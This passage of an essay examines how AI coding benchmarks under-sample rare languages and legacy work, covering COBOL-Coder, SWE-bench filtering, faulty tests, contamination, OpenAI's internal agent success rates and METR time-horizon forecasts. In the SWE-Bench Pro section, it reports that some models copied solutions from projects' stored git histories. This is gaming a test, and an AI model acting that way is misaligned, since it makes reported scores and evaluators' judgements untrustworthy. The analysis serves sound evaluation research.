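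COBOL attracted similar efforts early on. bloop's *Modernising Legacy Code with AI* introduced COBOLEval, a COBOL version of a well-known set of short Python exercises, and an accompanying model called mAInframer-1. At first, the best model on the benchmark solved only about 10% of the exercises.

Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *COBOL-Coder*, went much further. They collected 40,829 COBOL files from GitHub and tried to compile each one. When a file didn't compile, they had GPT-4o repair it using the compiler's error messages, for up to three rounds. This left 31,492 working files, or about 38 million tokens. The training data of StarCoder2, an open coding model, contains more than 3 trillion tokens of code, nearly 100,000 times as much.

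Since that was too little, the researchers had GPT-4o translate Java programs into COBOL, which produced 279,536 pairs that compiled. To check the translations, they had a model score how well each COBOL program matched the Java original, then had the COBOL translated back into Java and kept only the pairs in which the two Java versions were similar enough. They also added textbooks and tutorials, and had models write a task description for each program so that it could serve as an exercise with a solution.

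The larger version of COBOL-Coder, a specialised model with 14 billion parameters, solved 49.3% of COBOLEval, compared with 16.4% for GPT-4o. More of its programs compiled (74% against 42%), and those that compiled were more likely to be correct (about 67% against 39%), so it had learned more than syntax. However, it solved only 4.4% of the tasks on a second benchmark, COBOLCodeBench.

The training data may be part of the problem. A similarity score is a weaker filter than the tests in MultiPL-T, because a COBOL program that rounds a payment incorrectly can look almost identical to one that rounds it correctly. Such errors would pass the filter, and the model would learn them.

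Dau and colleagues also found a large difference between reading COBOL and writing it. COBOL-Coder succeeded on up to 84% of translations from COBOL to Java, but only 35% from Java to COBOL. Similarly, agents get high COBOL scores in Vals AI's benchmark, where they write Java, and models are better at translating Fortran to C++ than at writing new Fortran. AI may therefore become useful to companies leaving COBOL sooner than to those that want to keep and modify their COBOL code.

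The comparison with GPT-4o favours the specialised model, because GPT-4o was nearly two years old when the paper appeared in April 2026. The result shows that a small model with the right training can beat a general model from an earlier generation, but a newer general model might have closed much of the gap without any special effort from its developers.

A third approach is to build an environment in which the model can practise. This used to require new exercises, tests and software for every language. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by judging programs only on what they print for a given input, so one checker works for every language. To add Fortran, a developer can reuse the existing exercises and write a short configuration specifying how to compile and run Fortran programs.

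They used this environment to train a model with 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The model then rivalled open models with 16 to 70 billion parameters in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran. On these exercises, practice in the language helped about as much as making the model 4 to 17 times larger. If adding a language takes only a short configuration, developers can practically target languages with few users, as long as the tasks come with known outputs.

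### Targeting or general progress

How much of the jump on MultiLangBench came from OpenAI's work on rare languages, and how much came from a better model overall?

The clearest evidence that targeted training can be powerful comes from small models. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* gave several models extra training on Pharo, a little-used language, and compared each with its earlier version. The trained versions were substantially better at completing Pharo code, and also beat much larger models. General progress can't explain the improvement over the earlier versions, because the base model was the same. The method probably works on large models too, but the gain may be smaller if they already know more of the language.

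Many things changed at once with Astra, including how it keeps track of earlier work, which matters particularly for long projects such as building a database. An agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so earlier agents repeatedly summarised their work. OpenAI says each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. Its coding agent now lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work, and SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI credits this change for part of Astra's ability on complex tasks. If OpenAI used the feature on MultiLangBench, it would have helped in every language.

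Models can also get better at rare languages through general skills, even when developers don't target those languages. ITPro's *‘AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training’* describes a technique from the University of Southern California that let GPT-5 improve itself at Idris, a language with little public code. *Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (2025) compared four ways of helping models with such languages, including looking up reference material and using feedback, and found tool calling particularly effective. A model that gets better at using tools should therefore also get better at rare languages.

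Vals AI's COBOL results support the same conclusion. The 25 models at the 70% ceiling come from at least eight companies. Their ability to read COBOL and rewrite it in Java seems more likely to have come from general improvements in coding than from every company working on COBOL specifically.

General progress and targeting probably both contributed to Astra's score. General progress made it better at finishing a large piece of software, and targeting may have helped most in the languages where syntax and missing library knowledge had been holding it back. The published averages don't show which contributed more.

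They also don't show how long it took to close the gap. Sol and Astra came out two months apart, but OpenAI describes Astra as the product of years of research and investment, so some of the relevant training may have begun before Sol's release.

The Python control would help separate the two causes. Suppose both models built the same database in Python and the pass rate rose from 70% to 95%. That is a rise of 2.1 in log-odds, so only 0.8 of the 2.9 gain would be specific to the rarer languages. If the Python score hardly moved, nearly the whole gain would be specific to them. Even then, targeting wouldn't be the only possible explanation, because a generally better model might improve most in the languages where it started out weakest.

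Testing languages that OpenAI left out of its special training would therefore help. If Astra improved as much in those as in COBOL and Fortran, targeting individual languages can't have mattered much. Scores for other companies' models on MultiLangBench would also help, especially for models whose developers had never seen the test. A different task in the same languages, such as a scheduling program in COBOL, would be useful too, because practice at building databases could raise the score without making the model much better at COBOL.

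The most direct evidence would come from OpenAI training two copies of the same model, one with the rare-language material and one with an equal amount of ordinary code, then running both on the same tests. The Pharo researchers could make this kind of comparison because their models were small. It would be expensive for a model of Astra's size, though a shorter training run starting from a shared copy would provide much of the same evidence.

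## How benchmarks sample rare and undocumented work

MultiLangBench is unusual in testing rare languages. The best-known coding benchmarks contain hardly any rare work, although nobody set out to exclude it. Researchers need tasks they can collect in large numbers and score automatically, and popular open-source software is the easiest place to find them.

### From bug report to benchmark task

Many later benchmarks copy the way SWE-bench collects its tasks. One SWE-bench task comes from Robert Grosse's report of the faulty username check in Django.

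Jimenez and colleagues started from the 100 most downloaded Python packages of August 2023 and collected pull requests from 12 popular projects, including Django. They preferred popular projects because these tend to have better tests and clearer rules for contributors. The 12 projects had 93,139 pull requests in total.

The first filter kept a pull request only if the project had merged it, it resolved a reported issue, and it changed the project's test files. For the second filter, the researchers installed the project and ran the new tests before and after applying the fix. At least one test had to fail before the fix and pass after it. In Grosse's case, a suitable test gives Django a username ending in a line break and checks that Django rejects it.

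| Stage | Pull requests left | What the stage leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Collect from 12 popular Python projects | 93,139 | Other languages, private code, little-used projects |
| Merged, linked to an issue, changes test files | 11,407 | Rejected changes, problems nobody reported, changes without tests |
| Runs, and a test goes from failing to passing | 2,294 | Software that is hard to install, changes that no test detects |

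The second filter also dropped tasks whose tests called a function that the fix introduced, since an agent would have had to guess the function's name.

Only 2.5% of the pull requests became tasks. Each selection rule is sensible, but together they remove most of what makes rare work difficult. Choosing popular projects favours common tools, requiring an issue favours problems someone has described, and requiring a failing test favours bugs that an automated test can detect.

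The filters also changed the balance between projects. Django supplied 18% of the pull requests but 850 of the 2,294 tasks, or 37%. Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, had nearly as many pull requests as Django but only 184 tasks. This may be because automatic tests are harder to write for charts that look wrong, but the counts alone don't establish the reason.

Agents never see the tests. The original fixes are short, averaging 33 changed lines in 1.7 files, but the best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

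### Removing the vague tasks

Some of those failures came from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three checking each one. If any of the three found a serious problem, OpenAI discarded the task. Reviewers marked 38.3% of the tasks as too vague and 61.1% as having tests that might reject a correct solution. In total, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and drew the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

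GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the increase was not only due to the review selecting easy tasks.

In one faulty task, a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored one of its own options. In the issue, someone asked whether this was a mistake. To pass, an agent had to make the function warn that the option would be removed, using the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't read.

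No agent could reasonably pass that test, so OpenAI was right to want such tasks excluded. Removing tasks that depended on knowledge missing from the issue helped make the benchmark fairer. But new employees often face such tasks, and they get the missing knowledge by asking a colleague.

It also narrowed the sample further. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists 231 Django tasks among the 500, or 46%, and one from Flask, another Python web framework. Reviewers estimated that 196 of the tasks would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

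### Faulty tests and remembered answers

By February 2026, the highest score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Willison describes a run that used the same simple harness for every model, in which Claude Opus 4.5 led with 76.8% and the tenth-placed model scored 70.0%. These figures predate the current generation of models, but OpenAI had already stopped reporting scores on the benchmark by then.

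OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details of the original fix that the issue never mentioned, and others checked for features that the issue hadn't requested.

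By OpenAI's count, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If all of them were impossible, a model with no prior knowledge of the answers couldn't score above 84%, so a top score of 80.9% left little room for improvement. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, relying largely on an earlier review. OpenAI's figure seems more credible because its engineers looked closely at the tasks most likely to have flaws.

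Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. To check for it, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task. Given only the ID of Grosse's task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the details of his report and the fix, which changed one line in each of two username checks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a comment from a fix to an astronomy library.

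GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new option called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't specify. The model's reasoning included a note that Django had added an option of that name in about version 4.1. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to succeed on tasks they have seen.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had found little difference between most models' scores on older and newer tasks. The problem evidently grew as models improved and the benchmark became famous.

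Contamination can also exaggerate the gap between routine and rare work. A model is most likely to have memorised fixes from popular public projects, so when it scores lower on private or obscure code, part of the drop may come from having fewer memorised fixes to draw on rather than from the work being unfamiliar.

### What a different mix does to a score

Even if every task were sound and unseen, the score would depend on the mix of tasks. A benchmark score is a weighted average:

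score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where w is the share of tasks of each kind and p is the pass rate on that kind. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of routine tasks and 40% of rare ones. If 90% of the tasks are routine, it scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%. If 60% are routine, the same agent scores 73%.

The mix affects the apparent rate of progress too. Suppose a new model raises the pass rate on rare tasks to 70% and does no better on routine ones:

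| Routine/rare mix | Old model | New model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 89.5% | 92.5% | 3 |
| 60/40 | 73% | 85% | 12 |

On a benchmark made up mostly of routine tasks, a large improvement on rare tasks would raise the overall score only slightly. Such a benchmark can therefore hide rapid progress on rare tasks as easily as it hides a lag.

Reweighting can change which model ranks first. An agent that solves 92% of routine tasks and 60% of rare ones scores 88.8% on the 90/10 mix, slightly below the old model's 89.5%. On the 60/40 mix, it scores 79.2%, six points above the old model.

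A benchmark score also depends on whether tasks are weighted equally or by the hours they take. If 10% of tasks are rare but each takes four times as long as a routine one, rare tasks account for 31% of the working hours. Weighting by hours lowers the first agent's score from 89.5% to about 78%. An employer deciding how much labour an agent could replace would care more about the hour-weighted score.

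### The real mix of software work

Estimates of how programmers spend their time usually separate maintenance from new development. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that maintenance makes up 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) cites work estimating that up to 80% of effort goes into maintaining and developing existing systems. Both figures are second-hand, and the first comes from a 1995 edition of a book on managing software projects.

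Neither shows how much of the work is rare. Fixing Grosse's bug and changing the overtime rule in a COBOL payroll system are both maintenance. A benchmark could consist entirely of maintenance tasks and still draw them only from popular Python projects, as SWE-bench does.

Even in the 12 popular and well-run projects that SWE-bench drew from, 88% of pull requests failed the first filter. Some of these were bad changes that the projects had rejected, but the filter also excluded any merged change that had no linked issue or no new test.

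Public code can't be used to estimate the mix of routine and rare tasks in private software, because the owners of old business systems rarely publish their code. A bank could estimate its own mix by sorting a year of its maintenance requests, then weight a benchmark's results to match. This works only if the benchmark reports a separate pass rate for each kind of task, because a single overall score can't be reweighted.

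### Too few rare tasks to measure

Separate pass rates are useful only if there are enough tasks of each kind. Suppose a benchmark has 300 tasks, 15 of them rare, and an agent solves six of the 15. Its pass rate on rare tasks is 40%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 15) ≈ 0.25

or 25 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 65%. If the agent solves 95% of the other tasks, its overall score is about 92%, with a margin of only three points. The overall score looks precise even though the benchmark has measured almost nothing about rare work.

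If one model solves six of 15 rare tasks and a later model solves nine, the 20-point gain could easily be chance. Reducing the margin of error to five points would take about 370 rare tasks. If rare tasks stayed at 5% of the total, the whole benchmark would need about 7,400 tasks. Collecting rare tasks deliberately and weighting them afterwards would take much less work.

The formula also overstates how much a benchmark can show when many of its tasks come from the same project. Ten tasks from one COBOL payroll system provide less information about how well an agent handles COBOL in general than one task from each of ten systems, because an agent that misunderstands the payroll system may fail all ten of its tasks.

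### More languages

Kabir Khandpur's *SWE-bench Multilingual* extends the method to nine popular languages, with 300 tasks from 42 projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of them, compared with 63% on SWE-bench Verified. Another team built Multi-SWE-bench, which has 1,632 tasks in seven languages, including Java, Rust and C.

Khandpur's results by language don't simply follow popularity. The model solved 58% of the Rust tasks and 29% of those in C and C++, although the Rust fixes were longer on average. With 42 or 43 tasks per group, the margin of error on each figure is around 14 points, so the difference is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Khandpur notes that the tasks may be harder in some languages.

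Both benchmarks correct for the dominance of Python but leave most of the other filters in place. Khandpur chose languages from a survey of what developers use, then took projects from the 100 with the most GitHub stars (bookmarks) in each language. Khandpur dropped about 30% of those projects because they wouldn't build or took too long to build or test. Half of the fixes change ten lines or fewer. None of the nine languages is rare in the way COBOL or Gleam is.

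### Private code

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to include harder work and code that models hadn't seen. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects, and the fixes average 107 lines across four files. The public set of 731 tasks uses projects whose licences may discourage companies from training on them. Another 276 tasks come from 18 private codebases that the researchers bought from startups. The researchers are holding back the remaining 858 to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public set.

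Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* initially reported a top score of 23.3% on the public set, when leading models were scoring above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recommended it as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Within eight months of the first results, the top public score had risen to 80.3%.

The rise overstates progress because the first scores were artificially low. GPT-5 on its high setting solved 25.9% of the public tasks with a cost limit of $2, but 41.8% in Deng and colleagues' main results, a gain of about 16 points without a new model.

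The tasks were faulty as well. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks published the day after OpenAI's recommendation, found many tests that barely checked the required behaviour. In one task, the tests required an "is not one of" operator to behave like "is one of", so a correct implementation would fail.

OpenAI then did its own audit and withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Yet the top model failed fewer than 20% of all the public tasks, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. More seriously, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes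 the simple precaution of deleting all history after the original issue and blocking internet access.

The private tasks are better evidence of progress because their solutions aren't online, so models can't raise their scores by memorising public fixes. Claude Opus 4.1 led at first with 17.8%. By autumn 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led with 51.5%, according to Morph, a software vendor that reproduces Scale AI's leaderboard. Looser limits may also account for some of that gain.

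The gap between public and private code hasn't clearly closed. Opus 4.1 scored about five points lower on the private set than on the public one. Muse Spark 1.1 scored ten points lower, with a margin of error of 5.5 points on its private score. This could mean that private code remains harder, or that more of the answers on the public set were memorized or copied.

Private code isn't necessarily old or badly documented, either. Early-stage startups haven't had decades to accumulate unexplained rules, and their original programmers are often still there. The private set therefore tests work on unfamiliar code more than work on legacy software. Legacy-Bench partly covers legacy software, but with tasks written for the benchmark.

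### Longer maintenance

SWE-EVO uses larger tasks. An agent gets the notes for a software release, usually with the linked issues, and has to turn the previous version into the new one. The average task involves changes to 21 files and has 874 tests. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of the tasks, compared with 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

There are only 48 tasks, though, and they come from seven popular Python projects that earlier benchmarks had already used. Le and colleagues warn that a score of 25% has a 95% interval from 14.9% to 38.8%. They name GPT-5.4 as the best model, at 25%, but their table shows GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, at 39.6% with a harness called SWE-agent. With another harness, OpenHands, GLM-4.7 solved two tasks (4.2%) instead of 19. A difference that large makes it hard to treat either score as a property of the model.

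Difficulty also rose with the number of separate changes in a release. Tasks that no model solved combined about 15 pull requests on average, compared with fewer than two for the easiest group. SWE-EVO therefore mainly tests large jobs and provides little information about how agents handle unfamiliar tools.

SWE-CI follows projects for longer, with 100 tasks that cover an average of 233 days of real development each. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second changes the code to meet them. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds, so a poor early decision can cause problems later.

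Chen and colleagues searched all of GitHub for Python projects, a much wider search than SWE-bench's. But they required each project to have at least 500 stars, three years of active maintenance and a set of tests, and the software had to run without manual setup. Only 1,458 of 8,311 candidate stretches of project history passed that last step. Old software that depends on a particular machine or a forgotten setting would have little chance of being included.

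Most of the 20 models tested fully completed fewer than half of the tasks. In more than three-quarters of the tasks, most models also broke something that had previously worked, and only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this more than half the time. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, so performance on long maintenance work was improving too. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tests even longer jobs, and in June the leading agents solved fewer than 30% of them. It has only 20 tasks, too few to show much about any particular kind of work.

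### How long wider samples stayed hard

Several of these benchmarks have scores from more than one generation of models. The early figure for SWE-EVO comes from *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026).

| Benchmark | Early score | Later high score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2%, August 2024 | 80.9%, February 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public | 23.3%, September 2025 | 80.3%, eight months later |
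| SWE-Bench Pro, private | 17.8%, September 2025 | 51.5%, autumn 2026 |
| SWE-EVO | 21%, December 2025 | 39.6%, 2026 |

The results suggest that AI improves later on these tasks rather than remaining behind. Scores fell when benchmarks added private code or larger jobs, then rose within months, though the size of the gains is uncertain for the reasons above. Results on MultiLangBench and Vals AI's Code Migration suggest the same for rare languages. But every task in the table came with a description and an automatic test, so the pattern may not extend to work that has neither.

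### Does a test count as documentation?

One could argue that no benchmark can measure undocumented work. Whoever writes a test has to know what the software should do, and the test then records that knowledge. By this argument, any task that can be scored automatically is already partly documented.

SWE-Bench Pro, which is made from reported issues, adds a list of requirements that people wrote from the original fix and its tests, along with the names of any functions the tests call. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Some of the drop is an artefact, because tests that call a function by a particular name will reject a correct solution that uses another. Still, much of what the tests checked was missing from the issues, and people had to write it down to make the tasks fair.

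Benchmarks can measure how well agents recover undocumented behaviour, as long as the goal is to preserve it. The objection goes too far when it assumes that the agent knows what the grader knows, because an agent can't use a hidden test it can't read. The exact check in game decompilation doesn't reveal what a function is for, and an old program can serve as the test for a migration even if nobody understands it.

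Changing the behaviour is harder to test, because somebody must decide what the right result is. A benchmark could give that information to a person, or a program simulating one, and let the agent ask questions. In the payroll example, the agent would be told to simplify the pay rules, and a simulated clerk would know that the 3% supplement comes from a union agreement still in force. The agent would fail if it removed the supplement without asking.

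## What uneven gains mean for forecasts of automation

A company that regularly uses agents can measure their success without a benchmark by counting how many of the tasks assigned by its staff they finish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) does this for the company's own researchers. It estimates that agents doubled their success rate on one large group of tasks in seven months, but still did far better at some kinds of work than at others.

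### Uneven success inside OpenAI

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for tasks that agents finished without human help. The last three columns are derived from those rates.

| Estimated human time | March | October | Gain in points | Failures removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 30% | 1.05 |
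| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 25% | 1.28 |

Whether agents improved faster on the shorter or the longer tasks depends on the scale used, so the lag between the two groups is more informative. In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. If success on the shorter tasks rose steadily, it passed 35%, the October rate for the longer tasks, around the end of June. That puts the longer tasks three or four months behind, which fits the late-arrival view, though long tasks aren't necessarily rare.

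Success rates differed much more between kinds of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. Rarity doesn't obviously explain this gap. Few organisations train models on OpenAI's scale, so neither job can be common in public code. Serving may be harder because the code has to be correct and fast inside a private system, whereas a monitoring agent mostly has to notice when something looks wrong. Alternatively, the serving tasks may have been longer.

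The November figures use an updated version of the method in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title. In the September version, an AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI measured difficulty by the time a person would probably have needed. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably makes agents look better than they are on poorly documented work, where it is hardest to tell whether a result is right. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so "unaided" is a demanding standard.

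OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents do only monitoring and serving code, and their success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If monitoring goes from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Something like this may have happened, since the use of agents for monitoring increased notably between January and August. Researchers were also handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which would have pulled the average down, although sorting tasks by length removes some of that effect. OpenAI could correct for the mix by applying March's shares to October's success rates. It would be harder to correct for researchers learning which serving tasks an agent can manage.

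One anecdote in the September report suggests that agents can work well on private systems. OpenAI's staff say that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, and attendance fell so far that one team stopped. Outsiders could not have written publicly about most of that infrastructure, but an agent inside the company can read its code and error messages.

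### How slow parts limit the whole

Uneven success matters for forecasts because the parts of a job that don't speed up soon dominate it. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and agents make 80 of those hours ten times faster while the other 20 stay the same. The job now takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, so it is 3.6 times faster, not ten times. In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. The unchanged work was a fifth of the job and is now 71% of it. Even if agents did their part instantly, the job would take 20 hours, so the speed-up can't exceed five.

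| What changes next | Hours | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 | 3.6 |
| The fast part becomes 100 times faster instead of 10 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| The slow part becomes twice as fast | 18 | 5.6 |
| The slow part also becomes ten times faster | 10 | 10 |

Doubling the speed of the slow fifth of the work helps more than making everything else another ten times faster. If the slow fifth is made up of rare tasks on which agents continue to lag, the overall speed-up stays below five however good agents become at routine work. If agents learn those tasks two years later, the overall speed-up then jumps from 3.6 to 10, which a forecaster who had watched the plateau would probably not expect.

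OpenAI makes the same argument about its own research. It expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, with computing power as another limit.

The formula assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, but it can change. For example, if a bank moves its payroll system from COBOL to Java, maintaining that system becomes closer to routine work. The formula also leaves out new work that agents create for other people, such as checking ten times as many changes.

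The formula is hard to apply to a real organisation, as Anthropic's figures show. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, weighted by human working time, up from under 1% in February. If Claude had done that 26% instantly and nothing else had changed, the work would have gone 1.35 times as fast. Yet METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

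Both figures can be right, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead, and benchmark scores don't rise in proportion to hours worked. But METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the 26%.

### Code written and software shipped

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested whether bottlenecks of this kind occur in practice. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year would have included many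 people who were using AI privately.

| Activity | After adopting all three, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every step from writing code to releasing it. Interactive agents on their own raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%, while autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that people slow the later stages, because someone still has to review a pull request before merging it and decide when a new version is ready.

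They summarise the strength of the bottleneck as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra reviewing. A simplified single-stage version, in which code and reviewing start out equally important, shows what 0.25 means:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here Y is finished output, X is the amount of code and H is human effort, each starting at 1. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by 17.3 raises output by 26%, which is almost exactly the maximum gain possible from adding code with the same reviewers. With an elasticity of 1, the same increases in code would raise output by 41% and by more than 300%.

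More releases don't necessarily mean more use, either. The study also covered Apple's and Google's app stores, Chrome's extension store and the software site SourceForge. New applications became more common from mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome but barely on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The new programs may be worse, or people may need time to find them.

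The comparison group is reasonable, and the researchers checked that adopters weren't already speeding up before they got the tools. I am more cautious about the outcome measures, if only because a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one.

The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much legacy work happens. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) partly fills that gap with data on 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code changes, task tickets and calendar entries. Chen and Stratton found that AI assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains didn't fully reach the firms' output. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more of the changes needed revision.

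Neither study sorts tasks by how rare they are. Both found a bottleneck in reviewing and releasing software of all kinds, which supports the general mechanism but doesn't show that rare work is the slow part. Rare work could easily make the bottleneck worse. A reviewer can check a change to a popular Python library against its tests and manual, but may have to work out what a payroll program is for before approving a change to it.

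### The time-horizon trend

Many forecasts of automation start from METR's time horizons. In January 2026, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days under its previous set of tasks. The horizon grows about 17-fold in a year at the first rate and about 10-fold at the second, so a modest change to the tasks makes a large difference to a forecast.

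In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November and warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

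Long horizons are hard to measure because METR has to find tasks that the best models fail. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 89 days per doubling, that interval covers about eleven months of progress. The same article reports that METR had only 19 software tasks it expected to take people more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the few tasks the model couldn't do. METR also has to estimate human completion times more often for long tasks. David Rein of METR, quoted in Understanding AI, told people to take the warnings about noise literally.

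The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, correcting them would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with several allowances for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, whereas a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

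Witkin replies in *Against the METR graph* that the errors may differ between short and long tasks. Most of METR's testers were new to the work. Specialists might finish the long tasks much faster but save little time on the short ones, which would make the true trend flatter. But some of the evidence Witkin quotes suggests the opposite. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR's testers spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If newcomers lose a roughly fixed amount of time, as the contractors on METR's own code seemed to, the times for short tasks are proportionally the most inflated and the true trend is steeper.

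In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found another irregularity by estimating, from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, models that kept up the same doubling time beyond 30 minutes were improving faster than before.

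### Tasks unlike those in the sample

A reliable trend on METR's tasks may not hold for a bank's software tasks. Witkin could identify 35 of the groups of tasks in the original set, and 11 of those 35 had public solutions. Tasks with public solutions are about as different from rare, poorly documented work as a task can be, and a model may have memorised some of the answers. METR's tasks also rarely include a penalty for a single mistake or require the agent to deal with anyone else.

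Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, in which models have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at that set-up, but it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, too little to rule out an acceleration. It cautions that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

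A forecast depends most on whether rare tasks have a lower starting point, a slower trend or both. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours on routine tasks and 1.2 hours on rare ones. If both horizons double every 89 days, the rare one reaches 12 hours in about ten months and stays ten months behind. If the rare horizon takes twice as long to double, reaching 12 hours takes 19 months, and by then the gap has grown from tenfold to a hundredfold. METR found similar doubling times on its messier and tidier tasks, but it chose only tasks that a person could do from the instructions.

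### From 50% to 99%

Few employers would hand over a payroll system to an agent that succeeds half the time. Rearranging the curve that METR fits gives the longest task on which an agent reaches a required success rate p:

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/a)

As before, h is the 50% horizon and a is the steepness of the curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) cites METR's figures for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points imply that a is about 0.81, which gives the rest of the table. The last column assumes that a stays the same and that horizons double every 89 days.

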